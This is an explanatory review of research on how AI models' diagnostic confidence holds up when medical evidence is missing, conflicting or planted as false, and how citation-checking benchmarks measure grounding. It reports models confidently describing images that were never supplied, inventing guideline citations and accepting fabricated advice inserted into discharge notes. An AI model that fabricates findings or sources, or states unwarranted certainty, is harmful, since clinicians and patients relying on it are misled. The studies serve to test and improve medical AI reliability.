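The experiment has other limits. Rao and colleagues switched off the models' optional reasoning settings and did not compare the models with doctors. The cases are public, so some models may have been trained on them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), the general practitioner Susana Manso García says that medical students did the scoring, which makes it somewhat subjective. A model that gives a weak differential diagnosis may still do at least as well as a doctor when facts are scarce. Peter Attia MD points to a 2026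 study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1-preview had its largest advantage over physicians at early triage, when both had very little information.

### Images with most of the information removed

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, measured AI models' confidence both with the original images and with evidence removed. They used 58 microscope images of breast tissue, 26 malignant and 32 benign, and six general-purpose models current in March 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model classified the tissue as malignant or benign and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition, it was shown the stained tissue. In another, it was shown only a mask, a picture that marks where some of the cell nuclei are but has no colour, texture or surrounding tissue. Each model assessed each case five times, giving 1,740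 answers in each condition.

| | Tissue image | Mask only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.4% | 49.6% |
| Mean confidence | 79.8 | 67.6 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 10.4 points | 18.0 points |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | +5.6 points | −0.8 points |

With only the mask, the models were less accurate than always answering "benign", which would be correct in 55.2% of cases. A model choosing between two options without useful evidence should have a confidence of about 50%, so an average of 67.6% is far too high.

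Güler and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they describe the models' confidence as independent of accuracy. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points and confidence fell by 12.2, about 60% as much. However, confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones at all. The average also obscures large differences between models, whose mean confidence with the mask ranged from 55 to 81.

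Accuracy varied even more. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 99.3% to 50.3%, and its training data may have included this public dataset. Grok 4.2 called nearly everything malignant in both conditions. The prompt required one of the two labels, so a model could not decline to answer, although it could lower its confidence or choose "Uncertain guess" as its reason. Pathologists also don't diagnose from partial masks of nuclei. The experiment is good evidence that confidence can fall too little when an image loses most of its content, but the size of the gap may be different for the kinds of missing evidence that occur in hospitals.

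### Images that were never there

An image can fail to reach the model, for example when an upload fails. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 medical and non-medical categories, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them with no image attached. The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the absent image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. GPT-5 wrote a structured report of a normal chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on the left side of a nonexistent brain scan.

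Asadi and colleagues used a second model to judge whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. A response that did neither may sound certain, but it gives no numerical confidence to compare with accuracy. The researchers tested the models through programming interfaces and noticed that the ordinary chat versions pointed out the missing image more often.

*Mirage* also reports how often models get the right answer this way. On six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were gone. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran a similar test on questions from two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). They also picked out 175 of the *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5's results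 show how much its confidence ought to fall in each set:

| Questions | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image | Fall in confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 86.6% | 82.9% | 4 points |
| *NEJM* | 80.9% | 67.6% | 13 points |
| *NEJM*, image essential | 66.3% | 37.7% | 29 points |

The last column assumes that the model was well calibrated with the image. A model that stayed 83% confident on the *JAMA* questions without the image would be well calibrated, because the text alone is usually enough to answer them. The same confidence on the image-essential questions would be 45 points too high. Gu and colleagues did not record confidence, so it is unknown which of these descriptions fits GPT-5.

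GPT-4o, by contrast, often refused to answer the image-essential questions without the image, so it scored only 3.4%, far below the 20% expected from random guessing. A benchmark that counts only right answers ranks this more cautious behaviour last. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) shows the opposite behaviour in InternVL3-38B, an open model, which named the pituitary gland as the source of a mass whether it received the right scan, an unrelated picture or a blank one.

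### Why models answer anyway

Training is one possible explanation. Exams give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, so a random guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average, while an abstention earns none. Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on tasks with a right answer learn a bias toward answering, but they did not test this.

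Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out why ordinary training does so little to prevent the habit. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that ignores it, and show that

extra loss from ignoring the image = I(answer; image | question)

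The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If half of the training answers are "yes", ignoring the image raises the loss by 1 bit per question. If 90% are "no", it raises the loss by only 0.47 bits, because a model can do well by putting 90% on "no" every time. Ordinary training also contains no examples with missing or wrong images, so it never penalizes a model for answering them.

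They then tested this explanation by retraining an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different sets of examples. The test had 500 questions about ten kinds of images, from chest X-rays and pathology slides to scanned documents. They paired each question separately with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. They counted an answer as unsupported if it treated a blank or wrong image as if it showed what the question asked about.

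| Extra training examples | Unsupported answers, all blank and wrong images | Blank images | Wrong image of the same kind | Declined despite the right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Right images, plus unanswerable questions about them | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 0.4% |
| Right and blank images | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 0% |
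| Right, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 22.2% |

Further training on questions with suitable images made the model answer almost every question, including unanswerable ones. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions did not undo this, and training with blank images taught it to refuse only when the image was blank. Unsupported answers became rare only when the training included the same kinds of missing evidence as the test.

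The improvement had a drawback, since the model then declined 22% of questions that came with the right image. That share rose to 75% as Ahmed and colleagues blurred the image, so the model did decline more often when the evidence was worse.

A fuller version of the training reduced unsupported answers in all ten models tested, from 45–88% to 3–18%. The automated judge that counted these answers tended to overcount them compared with human raters. The experiments started from finished open models, so they show that answer-only training can produce the habit, but not that it did so in GPT-5 or Gemini. Larger Qwen2.5-VL models gave fewer unsupported answers before any extra training, 28% at 72 billion parameters compared with 45% at 7 billion.

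A second explanation is that models use clues in the text in place of the missing finding. *Mirage Probes* (2026) lists expectations raised by the text and regularities in the dataset among the possible sources. Experiments support this as an explanation of how models get answers right. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it outperformed leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

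Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options in each image-essential question with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20%, which is chance. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options are easy to rule out. GPT-5 had therefore been relying on familiar combinations of answer options when it lacked the image, and these are not available in clinical practice.

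The third explanation is that the prompt doesn't tell the model it may abstain. Wording does have a large effect. Ahmed and colleagues found that telling the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly doubled its unsupported answers to 90%, while telling it that it could abstain cut them to 7%. With the latter instruction, however, it also declined 38% of questions that came with the right image. Asadi and colleagues found that a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence made models describe absent images more often, most of them 90–100% of the time.

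However, models often don't abstain even when they are allowed to. The models in *When Confidence Fails* had an explicit way to abstain and used it in fewer than 40% of cases. When Gu and colleagues changed one wrong option to "Unknown", GPT-5 did not use it to abstain. Its accuracy without the image rose by about 5 points, as if it had one fewer serious option to consider.

These experiments explain why models answer and why their answers are often right. They provide much less evidence about why a model would give its answer a high confidence score, because most of them did not collect confidence scores.

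### The case for base rates

Sound reasoning can produce a right answer from little evidence. If 70% of patients with a certain complaint at a clinic have a viral infection, a doctor who knows only the complaint should name a viral infection as the most likely cause, and will be right 70% of the time. A model that does the same is using base rates soundly if its confidence is also 70%. On this view, the high scores without images show that the models have learned which diagnoses are common, and GPT-4o wasted useful knowledge by refusing to answer.

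Some results fit this poorly. Base rates are just as available to a model that has been told the image is missing, yet GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories of question when Asadi and colleagues told it that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess. The instruction may also have made it reason more cautiously, so this result is only suggestive. Base rates also have to come from the right patients. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times about a missing picture of a mole, melanoma was one of its most common diagnoses, although most moles are harmless. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this happens because people collect and publish images that show something noteworthy, so a model that fills in the most likely image from its training data will diagnose disease too often. Base rates also can't justify describing a dark patch on a mole that the model has not seen.

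A well-calibrated model and an overconfident one can give the same diagnoses, so they have to be distinguished by comparing their confidence with their accuracy on incomplete cases. In the clinic where 70% of patients with the complaint have the virus, a well-calibrated model given only the complaint states about 70% confidence in the virus, and an overconfident one states 95%. Repeating the test at a second clinic, where the virus causes only 40% of such complaints, would show whether the model's confidence reflects base rates at all. If the model knows which clinic the patient is from, its confidence in the virus should fall to about 40%.

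## Confidence when findings conflict or mislead

A patient's record can contain many findings and still support a diagnosis poorly, because the findings conflict or some of them are wrong. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, tested how conflict affects a language model's confidence, using the overlap between Alzheimer-type decline and depression in older patients. Both conditions can impair memory and thinking, and one patient can show signs of both.

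### Signs of dementia and depression together

Nazzal built 45 fictional cases from a bank of cues. Poor delayed recall and gradual decline reported by relatives favoured Alzheimer-type disease, while low mood, poor sleep and variable effort favoured depression. Each cue had a hidden weight, and the sum of the weights placed a case at one of five levels, from strongly Alzheimer-type through equivocal to strongly depressive. At each level, some cases were clear, some contained cues for both conditions, and some lacked an item such as cognitive testing. Nazzal gave each case to OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano model with three different prompts. The model had to choose one of the two diagnoses and give the probability that its choice was correct.

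Excluding the equivocal vignettes, which had no right answer, the model was correct in 93.5% of trials and its confidence averaged 78.4%. Nazzal calls this mild underconfidence. All seven errors occurred on vignettes that moderately favoured Alzheimer-type disease, five of them on those with conflicting cues.

| Evidence favours | Information | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer-type, moderately | Clear | 85.0% | 100% |
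| Alzheimer-type, moderately | Conflicting | 72.8% | 44.4% |
| Alzheimer-type, moderately | Missing | 68.9% | 77.8% |
| Depression, moderately | Clear | 80.6% | 100% |
| Depression, moderately | Conflicting | 75.6% | 100% |
| Depression, moderately | Missing | 71.1% | 100% |
| Neither | Clear | 70.0% | – |
| Neither | Conflicting | 70.6% | – |
| Neither | Missing | 64.4% | – |

The 44.4% accuracy comes from only nine trials, of which the model got four right. A model with a true accuracy of 72.8% would get four or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance. That calculation assumes the trials were independent, but they consisted of three vignettes with three prompts each, so one difficult vignette could account for three of the five errors. The 44.4% result is also the worst of twelve conditions, and the worst of twelve small samples will usually look bad. The 28-point gap is a reason to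 run a larger test, and Nazzal describes the experiment as a pilot.

The overall underconfidence is hard to interpret too, because the "correct" diagnosis is just the one the hidden weights favoured. Suppose that 75% of real patients who match a vignette have Alzheimer-type disease. An ideal doctor would choose that diagnosis every time with 75% confidence. The benchmark would mark every answer correct, so the doctor would look 25 points underconfident. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 showed this pattern, making no errors with an average confidence of 78.6%.

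The equivocal vignettes give clearer evidence of overconfidence. Nazzal designed them to support neither diagnosis, so confidence in either should be about 50%, but GPT-4.1-nano's average confidence ranged from 64% to 71%. It also tended to choose depression. In all 27 of these trials, however, its output indicated that more information was needed, which a clinician who read only the confidence figure would have missed.

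Nazzal concludes that the model responded to missing findings but not to conflicting ones. In a statistical analysis, missing information lowered the model's confidence by 4.8 points, while conflict lowered it by only 0.1. But that analysis held the net balance of the findings constant, and conflict lowers confidence mainly by shifting that balance. Without this adjustment, confidence averaged 81% for clear vignettes, 77% for conflicting ones and 71% for those with missing information. The small adjusted effect may be appropriate, because findings that cancel out should leave the probability unchanged, as they did for the earlier patient with six tests.

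### What confidence is right when experts disagree

For an ambiguous case, the ideal confidence is the share of patients with the same findings who have the disease. Researchers can estimate this share if a later test, such as a biopsy, settles each diagnosis. But these results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test, and these patients may be more likely than others to have the disease.

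When no test can establish the diagnosis, researchers often ask a panel of experts and treat the majority's answer as correct. If six of ten doctors choose Alzheimer-type disease and four choose depression, this method labels the case as if all ten had agreed. Using the proportions instead sets the system's target confidence in Alzheimer-type disease at 60%.

A panel's proportions can still differ from the right probability. Suppose 70 of every 100 patients with certain findings have Alzheimer-type disease, and all ten doctors on a panel know this. Each will name Alzheimer-type disease as the more likely diagnosis, so the vote is 10 to 0 even though every doctor is only 70% sure. A system that gives 70% is perfectly calibrated against the patients' outcomes but 30 points underconfident against the vote. Averaging the doctors' probabilities instead of counting their votes would give the right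 target here, but it would not help if the doctors shared a mistaken view of the disease.

Experts can also discuss a case until they agree. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists separately graded 1,200 AI answers to questions about radiology reports. On 65 answers that they graded differently, their agreement was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then met with a senior colleague and read the reasons that another AI model had given for its own grades, and agreement rose to 0.85. In one case this revealed that an answer had said there were "no serious fractures" when the report listed four broken ribs. But people who read the same argument may agree because it persuaded them, even if it is wrong, so the final grades are a weak independent check on the model that supplied the reasons.

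### How far a new finding should shift a diagnosis

Medical educators use the script concordance test to assess judgment under this kind of uncertainty. As *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes it, a candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, learns one new fact, and rates how that fact affects the diagnosis. A typical scale runs from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The candidate in effect judges the finding's likelihood ratio without stating it as a number, and an answer of 0 corresponds to a ratio close to 1.

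Scoring uses the whole panel's answers. In *Contribution of an Early Internal Medicine Rotation to the Clinical Reasoning Learning*, a French study of trainee doctors, 18 experienced internists supplied the reference answers, and each response earned from 0 to 1 point depending on how the internists answered. Under the usual rule, an answer's credit is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If 9 experts choose +1, 6 choose 0 and 3 choose +2, those answers earn 1, 0.67 and 0.33 points.

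Even specialists don't score 100% on such a test, because they disagree with one another. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) reported average scores of 77 for radiation oncologists, 71 for residents in the field and 52 for medical students.

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues turned the method into a benchmark for language models, with 750 questions from ten collections. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compared four models with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes the version published in 2025, which covered ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, and GPT-4o scored 63.9%. The models specially trained in step-by-step reasoning matched or beat students on several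 of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

The pattern of errors is more relevant to confidence than the scores are. The models too often gave ratings at the ends of the scale, and they often changed their ratings in response to new facts that should have made no difference. McCoy found that they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. Even small errors like these add up. If a model starts at 50% and treats an irrelevant detail as if it had a likelihood ratio of 3, its probability rises to 75%. A second such detail raises it to 90% and a third to 96%, when it should have stayed at 50%.

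PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. The scores only partly support this, since three reasoning models (o1-preview, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored below GPT-4o, but another, o3, scored highest. These models are now more than a year old. The benchmark measures agreement with doctors about a single step, so it can't show whether a model's final probability matches patient outcomes.

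An AI system can also mislead later readers by rewriting a doubtful finding as a definite one. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested three language models on 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 expressions of uncertainty, such as "possible pneumonia". The rate at which the models preserved the original degree of uncertainty was often below 50%. If a summary drops the word "possible", a diagnostic system that later reads it cannot detect that the evidence was weak, so high confidence in pneumonia would be reasonable even though the record is misleading.

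### A fracture that the report did not confirm

In their main experiment, Shin and colleagues tested whether extra information about a patient can mislead a model. They took 200 radiology reports from a Boston hospital and used GPT-4o to write ten questions about each, in the voice of a patient. Three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) answered every question twice, first with only the report and then with the report plus details such as the patient's age, sex, race and insurance. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers.

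One question was exactly where the "4th rib fx" (fracture) was. The report described no relevant change since the previous image. Given only the report, Grok 4 answered that the report did not confirm a rib fracture. Given the personal details as well, it explained how such a fracture usually heals, "especially at age 87", and mentioned that Medicare should cover follow-up visits. Gemini gave the second answer the worst grade. Grok 4's confidence was at least 8 out of 10 for all seven of its answers with that grade.

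Shin and colleagues blame the patient's age and other details for the error, but the question already included the fracture. GPT-4o took the terms for its questions from the reports, so the abbreviation may have come from the doctor's reason for ordering the scan. "No relevant change" also doesn't rule out a fracture that was there before. Grok 4 wrongly treated an unconfirmed fracture as established. An 87-year-old who has fallen does have a higher chance of a broken rib, and a model asked to estimate that chance should use her age, but her age can't show what the radiologist saw.

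On average, the personal details made little difference. They raised the odds of an inadequate answer by 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 24%. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point for Grok 4, 0.1 for GPT-4o mini and 1.3 for Claude, and none of these drops was statistically significant by itself. The paper stresses that 317 answers were fully correct without the details and got worse with them. But the change in accuracy implies that about 270 others went from inadequate to fully correct, so many of the changes in both directions may be noise.

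The confidence results should be read with similar care. Shin and colleagues report that 88% of the most serious errors came with a confidence of 8 or more, but Grok 4 and GPT-4o mini gave ratings that high to more than 99% of all their answers. Their ratings were uninformative, but they were no higher for serious errors than for other answers. Claude's ratings were a little more useful, because it gave 8 or more to about 97% of its answers overall but to only 62% of its most serious errors.

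Even the number of serious errors is doubtful. The paper gives it as 131 in one place, but its figures for the three models add up to 146 in another. Gemini had given the worst grade to 17 of the 1,200 answers the radiologists checked. The radiologists upheld only 3 of those grades and judged 11 of the other answers fully accurate.

### Clean, distracting and retrieved evidence

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed the evidence while keeping the questions the same. They tested 34 locally run models under six conditions on RadSaFE-200, their benchmark of 200 text-based multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error.

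They measure confidence as the consistency of a model's answers over repeated runs, not as the confidence the model states. They calculate consistency from entropy, as Han and colleagues did, and call a high-risk error dangerously overconfident if its consistency is at least 80%.

| Evidence supplied | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
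| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model can take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The clinicians who wrote the explanations knew the right answers, so the second row shows the most that good evidence could achieve. No hospital could supply such explanations for an undiagnosed patient. Adding one distracting sentence raised the average number of high-risk errors per model from about 5 to 7 out of 200. The average consistency of these errors also rose, from 85% to 88%, although a model that noticed the conflict should have become less consistent. This rise is small and based on only a few errors per model. The distraction was also mild, because the rest of the explanation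 still supported the right answer. In an ambiguous patient record, the evidence on the two sides may be about equally strong.

Compared with no evidence, a multi-step search of Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, raised accuracy by nearly 5 points and lowered high-risk errors, but left dangerously overconfident errors at 8.0%. These overconfident errors became more common in 18 of the 34 models and less common in 14. The consistency of high-risk errors also rose, from 88% without evidence to 93% with the search.

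This may be partly because every run received the same search report. If that report favours a wrong option, all the runs tend to choose it, and the consistency measure is then highest for an error that the evidence caused. Combining different models doesn't remove the problem. When Wind and colleagues had groups of three models vote, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions without added evidence, and on 6.5% with text from a single search.

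### False details planted in notes

Researchers can also plant a falsehood so that they know which part of the evidence is wrong. Mahmud Omar and colleagues did this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* explains that they added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. They also tested health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios. In one altered note, described in HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus was advised to drink cold milk.

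The discharge notes misled models more often than the social media posts did. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) reports a 47% error rate for the notes. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, told HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* that the wording of a claim affects the models more than whether it is correct. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, though *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* notes exceptions. Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai reports nine leading models and more than a million prompts, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

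The study tested whether models could detect false medical information and identify faulty reasoning. These tasks measure how often a model accepts a false claim but not how confident it is, and accepting a claim with 55% confidence is very different from accepting it with 99%. The discharge notes contained false treatment advice, and a false symptom or test result might affect a diagnosis differently.

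It matters whether a reader could have spotted the falsehood. Cold milk is not a treatment for bleeding, so a model with ordinary medical knowledge has grounds to reject it. For a test of orthodontic advice in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) wrote 45 items with even clearer falsehoods. Each item names something that does not exist, so any answer that describes it must be unsupported. A plausible but false blood result gives a reader no such grounds for suspicion. In the earlier example of the tired patient with the swapped sample, the negative antibody test was the result most patients like her would have.

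### Being misled and being overconfident

As with the swapped sample, a confident mistake alone doesn't prove overconfidence. If a calibrated system gives every answer 90% confidence, one in ten will still be wrong, perhaps often because the evidence was misleading, and all of its errors will have high confidence. The share of errors made with high confidence, such as the 88% in the radiology study, therefore can't establish overconfidence. Researchers have to compare confidence with accuracy across all answers, including the correct ones.

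In RadSaFE-200, with one distracting sentence, the models averaged 97.3% consistency and 92.5% accuracy, a gap of about 5 points. The gap was 19 points with no evidence and 17 with the multi-step search. Consistency is not a probability of being right, so these gaps are only a rough guide. But they suggest that the distracting sentence caused less overconfidence than either of the other two conditions, even though it increased dangerous errors compared with the clean explanation.

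The right level of confidence also depends on how common misleading evidence is. Let *a* be a system's accuracy on sound records, *b* its accuracy on records with a misleading entry, and *r* the share of records that have one. If the system can't tell the two kinds of record apart, then

right confidence = (1 − r) × a + r × b

Suppose the system is right 95% of the time on sound records and 25% of the time on misleading ones. In a hospital where 2% of records are misleading, its confidence should be 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 25%, or about 94%. If 20% are misleading, it should be 81%. In an experiment that plants a false entry in every record, accuracy would be 25%, and a system that was well calibrated in the first hospital would look 69 points overconfident.

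Tests that alter every case measure how easily a system is misled. To measure its calibration as well, researchers would need to mix altered and unaltered cases in about the proportion that occurs in care. They would need to know that proportion, which probably differs between hospitals and between kinds of error. For example, a system that makes no allowance for false entries might give 95% in two hospitals with different error rates. That figure would be almost right in one hospital and 14 points too high in the other.

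Misleading evidence can look as strong as sound evidence. Two patient records can be identical word for word even though the laboratory swapped the blood sample in one case. Any confidence measure that uses only the record must give both the same value, which can at best match the average accuracy over all records that look like these two. The same limit applies to a false statement in a cited reference work or an invented expert consensus, if nothing in the text shows that it is false.

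Telling the two patients apart requires information from outside the record, such as a repeat test, the label on the sample tube or an earlier result. In the celiac example, the false negative test lowered the probability of disease from 10% to about 1%. Suppose the clinic then finds an older, positive antibody test for the same patient. If the two tests are independent, the positive result multiplies the odds by 18 and raises the probability to 17%. The conflicting findings make the evidence ambiguous, so a system that was 99% confident she did not have the disease should lower its confidence to 83% and request another test.

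## What source-grounding and provenance checks test

A diagnostic system can cite evidence for what it claims, such as a laboratory entry in the patient's record or a passage in a clinical guideline. A provenance check tests whether a cited item exists and where it came from. A source-grounding check tests whether the item supports the claim attached to it. These checks can also cover whether the item concerns the right patient and finding, and whether the system retrieved the relevant evidence at all. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and none of them measures whether its confidence in the diagnosis is justified.

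### How a check works

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 750 questions about anonymized hospital records and checked the citations in their reports. The questions are of 25 types, with 30 patients for each. One type is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. Healthy kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood, so a rise in its level suggests injury. A rise counts if the level reaches 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline or 1.5 times the baseline.

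Suppose an agent answers yes for an invented patient and makes five claims:

| Claim | Cited item | Does it exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan took place at 2 pm on Monday | Radiology report | yes | yes |
| Creatinine was 0.9 mg/dL before the scan | Laboratory entry | yes | yes |
| Creatinine was 1.4 mg/dL on Tuesday evening | Laboratory entry | yes | yes |
| The patient received contrast dye | Order for the dye | yes | no, because staff may not have carried out the order |
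| Her blood pressure fell during the scan | Clinical note | no | no |

The check begins by splitting the report into separate claims, which is usually a job for a language model. A simple program then looks up each cited record number in the log of everything the agent retrieved. Finally, a language model compares each claim with its cited evidence and classifies it as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. This gives two measures of citation precision:

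record-identifier precision = cited record numbers found in the log ÷ all cited record numbers = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80

claim-level precision = supported claims ÷ all claims = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60

Citation precision covers only what the agent wrote. To measure what it left out, CliniCARE-Bench uses a list of required evidence for each type of question. Clinicians helped specify which tables of the record an agent should search and which findings it should report. If the agent searched three of four required tables, its retrieval coverage is 0.75. If the required findings are the earlier creatinine level, the later levels, the time of the scan and whether the patient is on long-term dialysis, and the agent reported all but the last, its finding coverage is also 0.75.

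That omission could change the answer. The creatinine thresholds don't apply to a patient on long-term dialysis, so the correct verdict for her would be "medically ambiguous". Agents in the benchmark can also choose "yes", "no" or "lack of data".

### Does the source exist?

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems. The table shows six of them and the range for all 16.

| System | Record-identifier precision | Claim-level precision | Retrieval coverage | Finding coverage | Verdict accuracy | Expected calibration error |
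|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.843 | 75.6% | 0.064 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.988 | 0.869 | 0.818 | 0.744 | 73.9% | 0.046 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.998 | 0.964 | 0.878 | 0.763 | 76.1% | 0.090 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.871 | 0.737 | 66.8% | 0.229 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.689 | 0.604 | 72.7% | 0.256 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.997 | 0.940 | 0.900 | 0.767 | 66.5% | 0.156 |
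| All 16 systems | 0.985–1.000 | 0.869–0.971 | 0.689–0.900 | 0.604–0.843 | 65.3–76.1% | 0.046–0.262 |

Record-identifier precision was nearly perfect for every system, so it could not distinguish between them, although their verdict accuracy differed by almost 11 points. The accuracy figures need some caution because a vote of three AI models supplied most of the "correct" verdicts. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of 70 agreed with 64, but they worked from the models' reports rather than searching the records themselves.

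Invented references were more common when the agents cited medical guidelines and other policies. Each of these citations gives a document and a range of lines, and a program can check whether both exist. For every system, both existed in at least 95% of these citations. But Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 303 policy citations to documents or lines that didn't exist, and MiniMax M3 produced 159, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced none.

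Provenance checks are best at catching made-up references. The checking program needs no medical judgement, gives the same result every time and can block a false reference before a doctor sees it. A near-perfect score means only that the agent did not make up its references.

### Does the source support the claim?

The best system in CliniCARE-Bench made about 3% of its claims without supporting evidence, and the worst made 13%. These unsupported claims were three to five times as likely to be unverifiable as to be contradicted by the evidence, which suggests that the agents mostly went beyond their evidence rather than misreading it.

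Their use of guidelines was much weaker. Among policy citations that led to a real passage, the share that supported the attached claim ranged from 47% to 81%. Chatrath and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because the grading models sometimes did not count claims as supported even when they closely followed the source's wording.

Another problem is that GPT-5.5 was the only grader for claim-level precision, and the five OpenAI systems took the top five places. Chatrath and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 came fourth among those five, which is evidence against simple self-preference. But GPT-5.5 could still favour reports written in the style that OpenAI's models share. Grading the same reports twice moved the scores by at most 0.02, which shows that the grader is consistent but doesn't rule out this bias.

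Systems that supported more of their individual claims also did not tend to give more accurate verdicts or better-calibrated confidence. Across the 16 systems, rankings by claim-level precision and by accuracy had a slight negative correlation (−0.28). Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had the lowest claim-level precision and the best calibration, while GPT-5.6 Luna supported 96.5% of its claims but had an expected calibration error of 0.229.

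Citations support claims far less reliably in consumer search. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) studied Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, in *Does the Citation Matter?*. In September 2026 they searched for 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, and received 3,474 usable overviews containing 24,060 statements. The researchers could check about half of the statements against cited pages. Another 21% were factual claims with no citation.

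HallOumi, a model trained to compare text with its sources, judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the checkable statements. Two people then judged 100 statements themselves. HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 that they considered supported, a sensitivity of 76.1%, and rejected 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported, a specificity of 90.9%. It was therefore too strict, and a standard formula corrects for this:

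corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

The 56.7% estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval (45.3% to 68.6%) because it depends on only 100 human judgements. Two scoring rules probably inflate it. A statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences had support. The researchers also counted a statement as supported if any readable page backed it, but left it out if no readable page did and another cited page would not load, which excluded 2,618 statements.

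In one unsupported statement, the overview advised a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake. None of the pages it cited recommended this.

Agnoli and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to score the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The share of supported statements had almost no correlation with accuracy and completeness (0.01). Overviews without sources earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with sources earned 39.2%. One possible explanation is that the model writes its answer largely from what it learned in training and finds pages to cite afterwards, but the study can't confirm this. The study also covers general health information rather than the diagnosis of individual patients.

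### Does it concern this patient and this finding?

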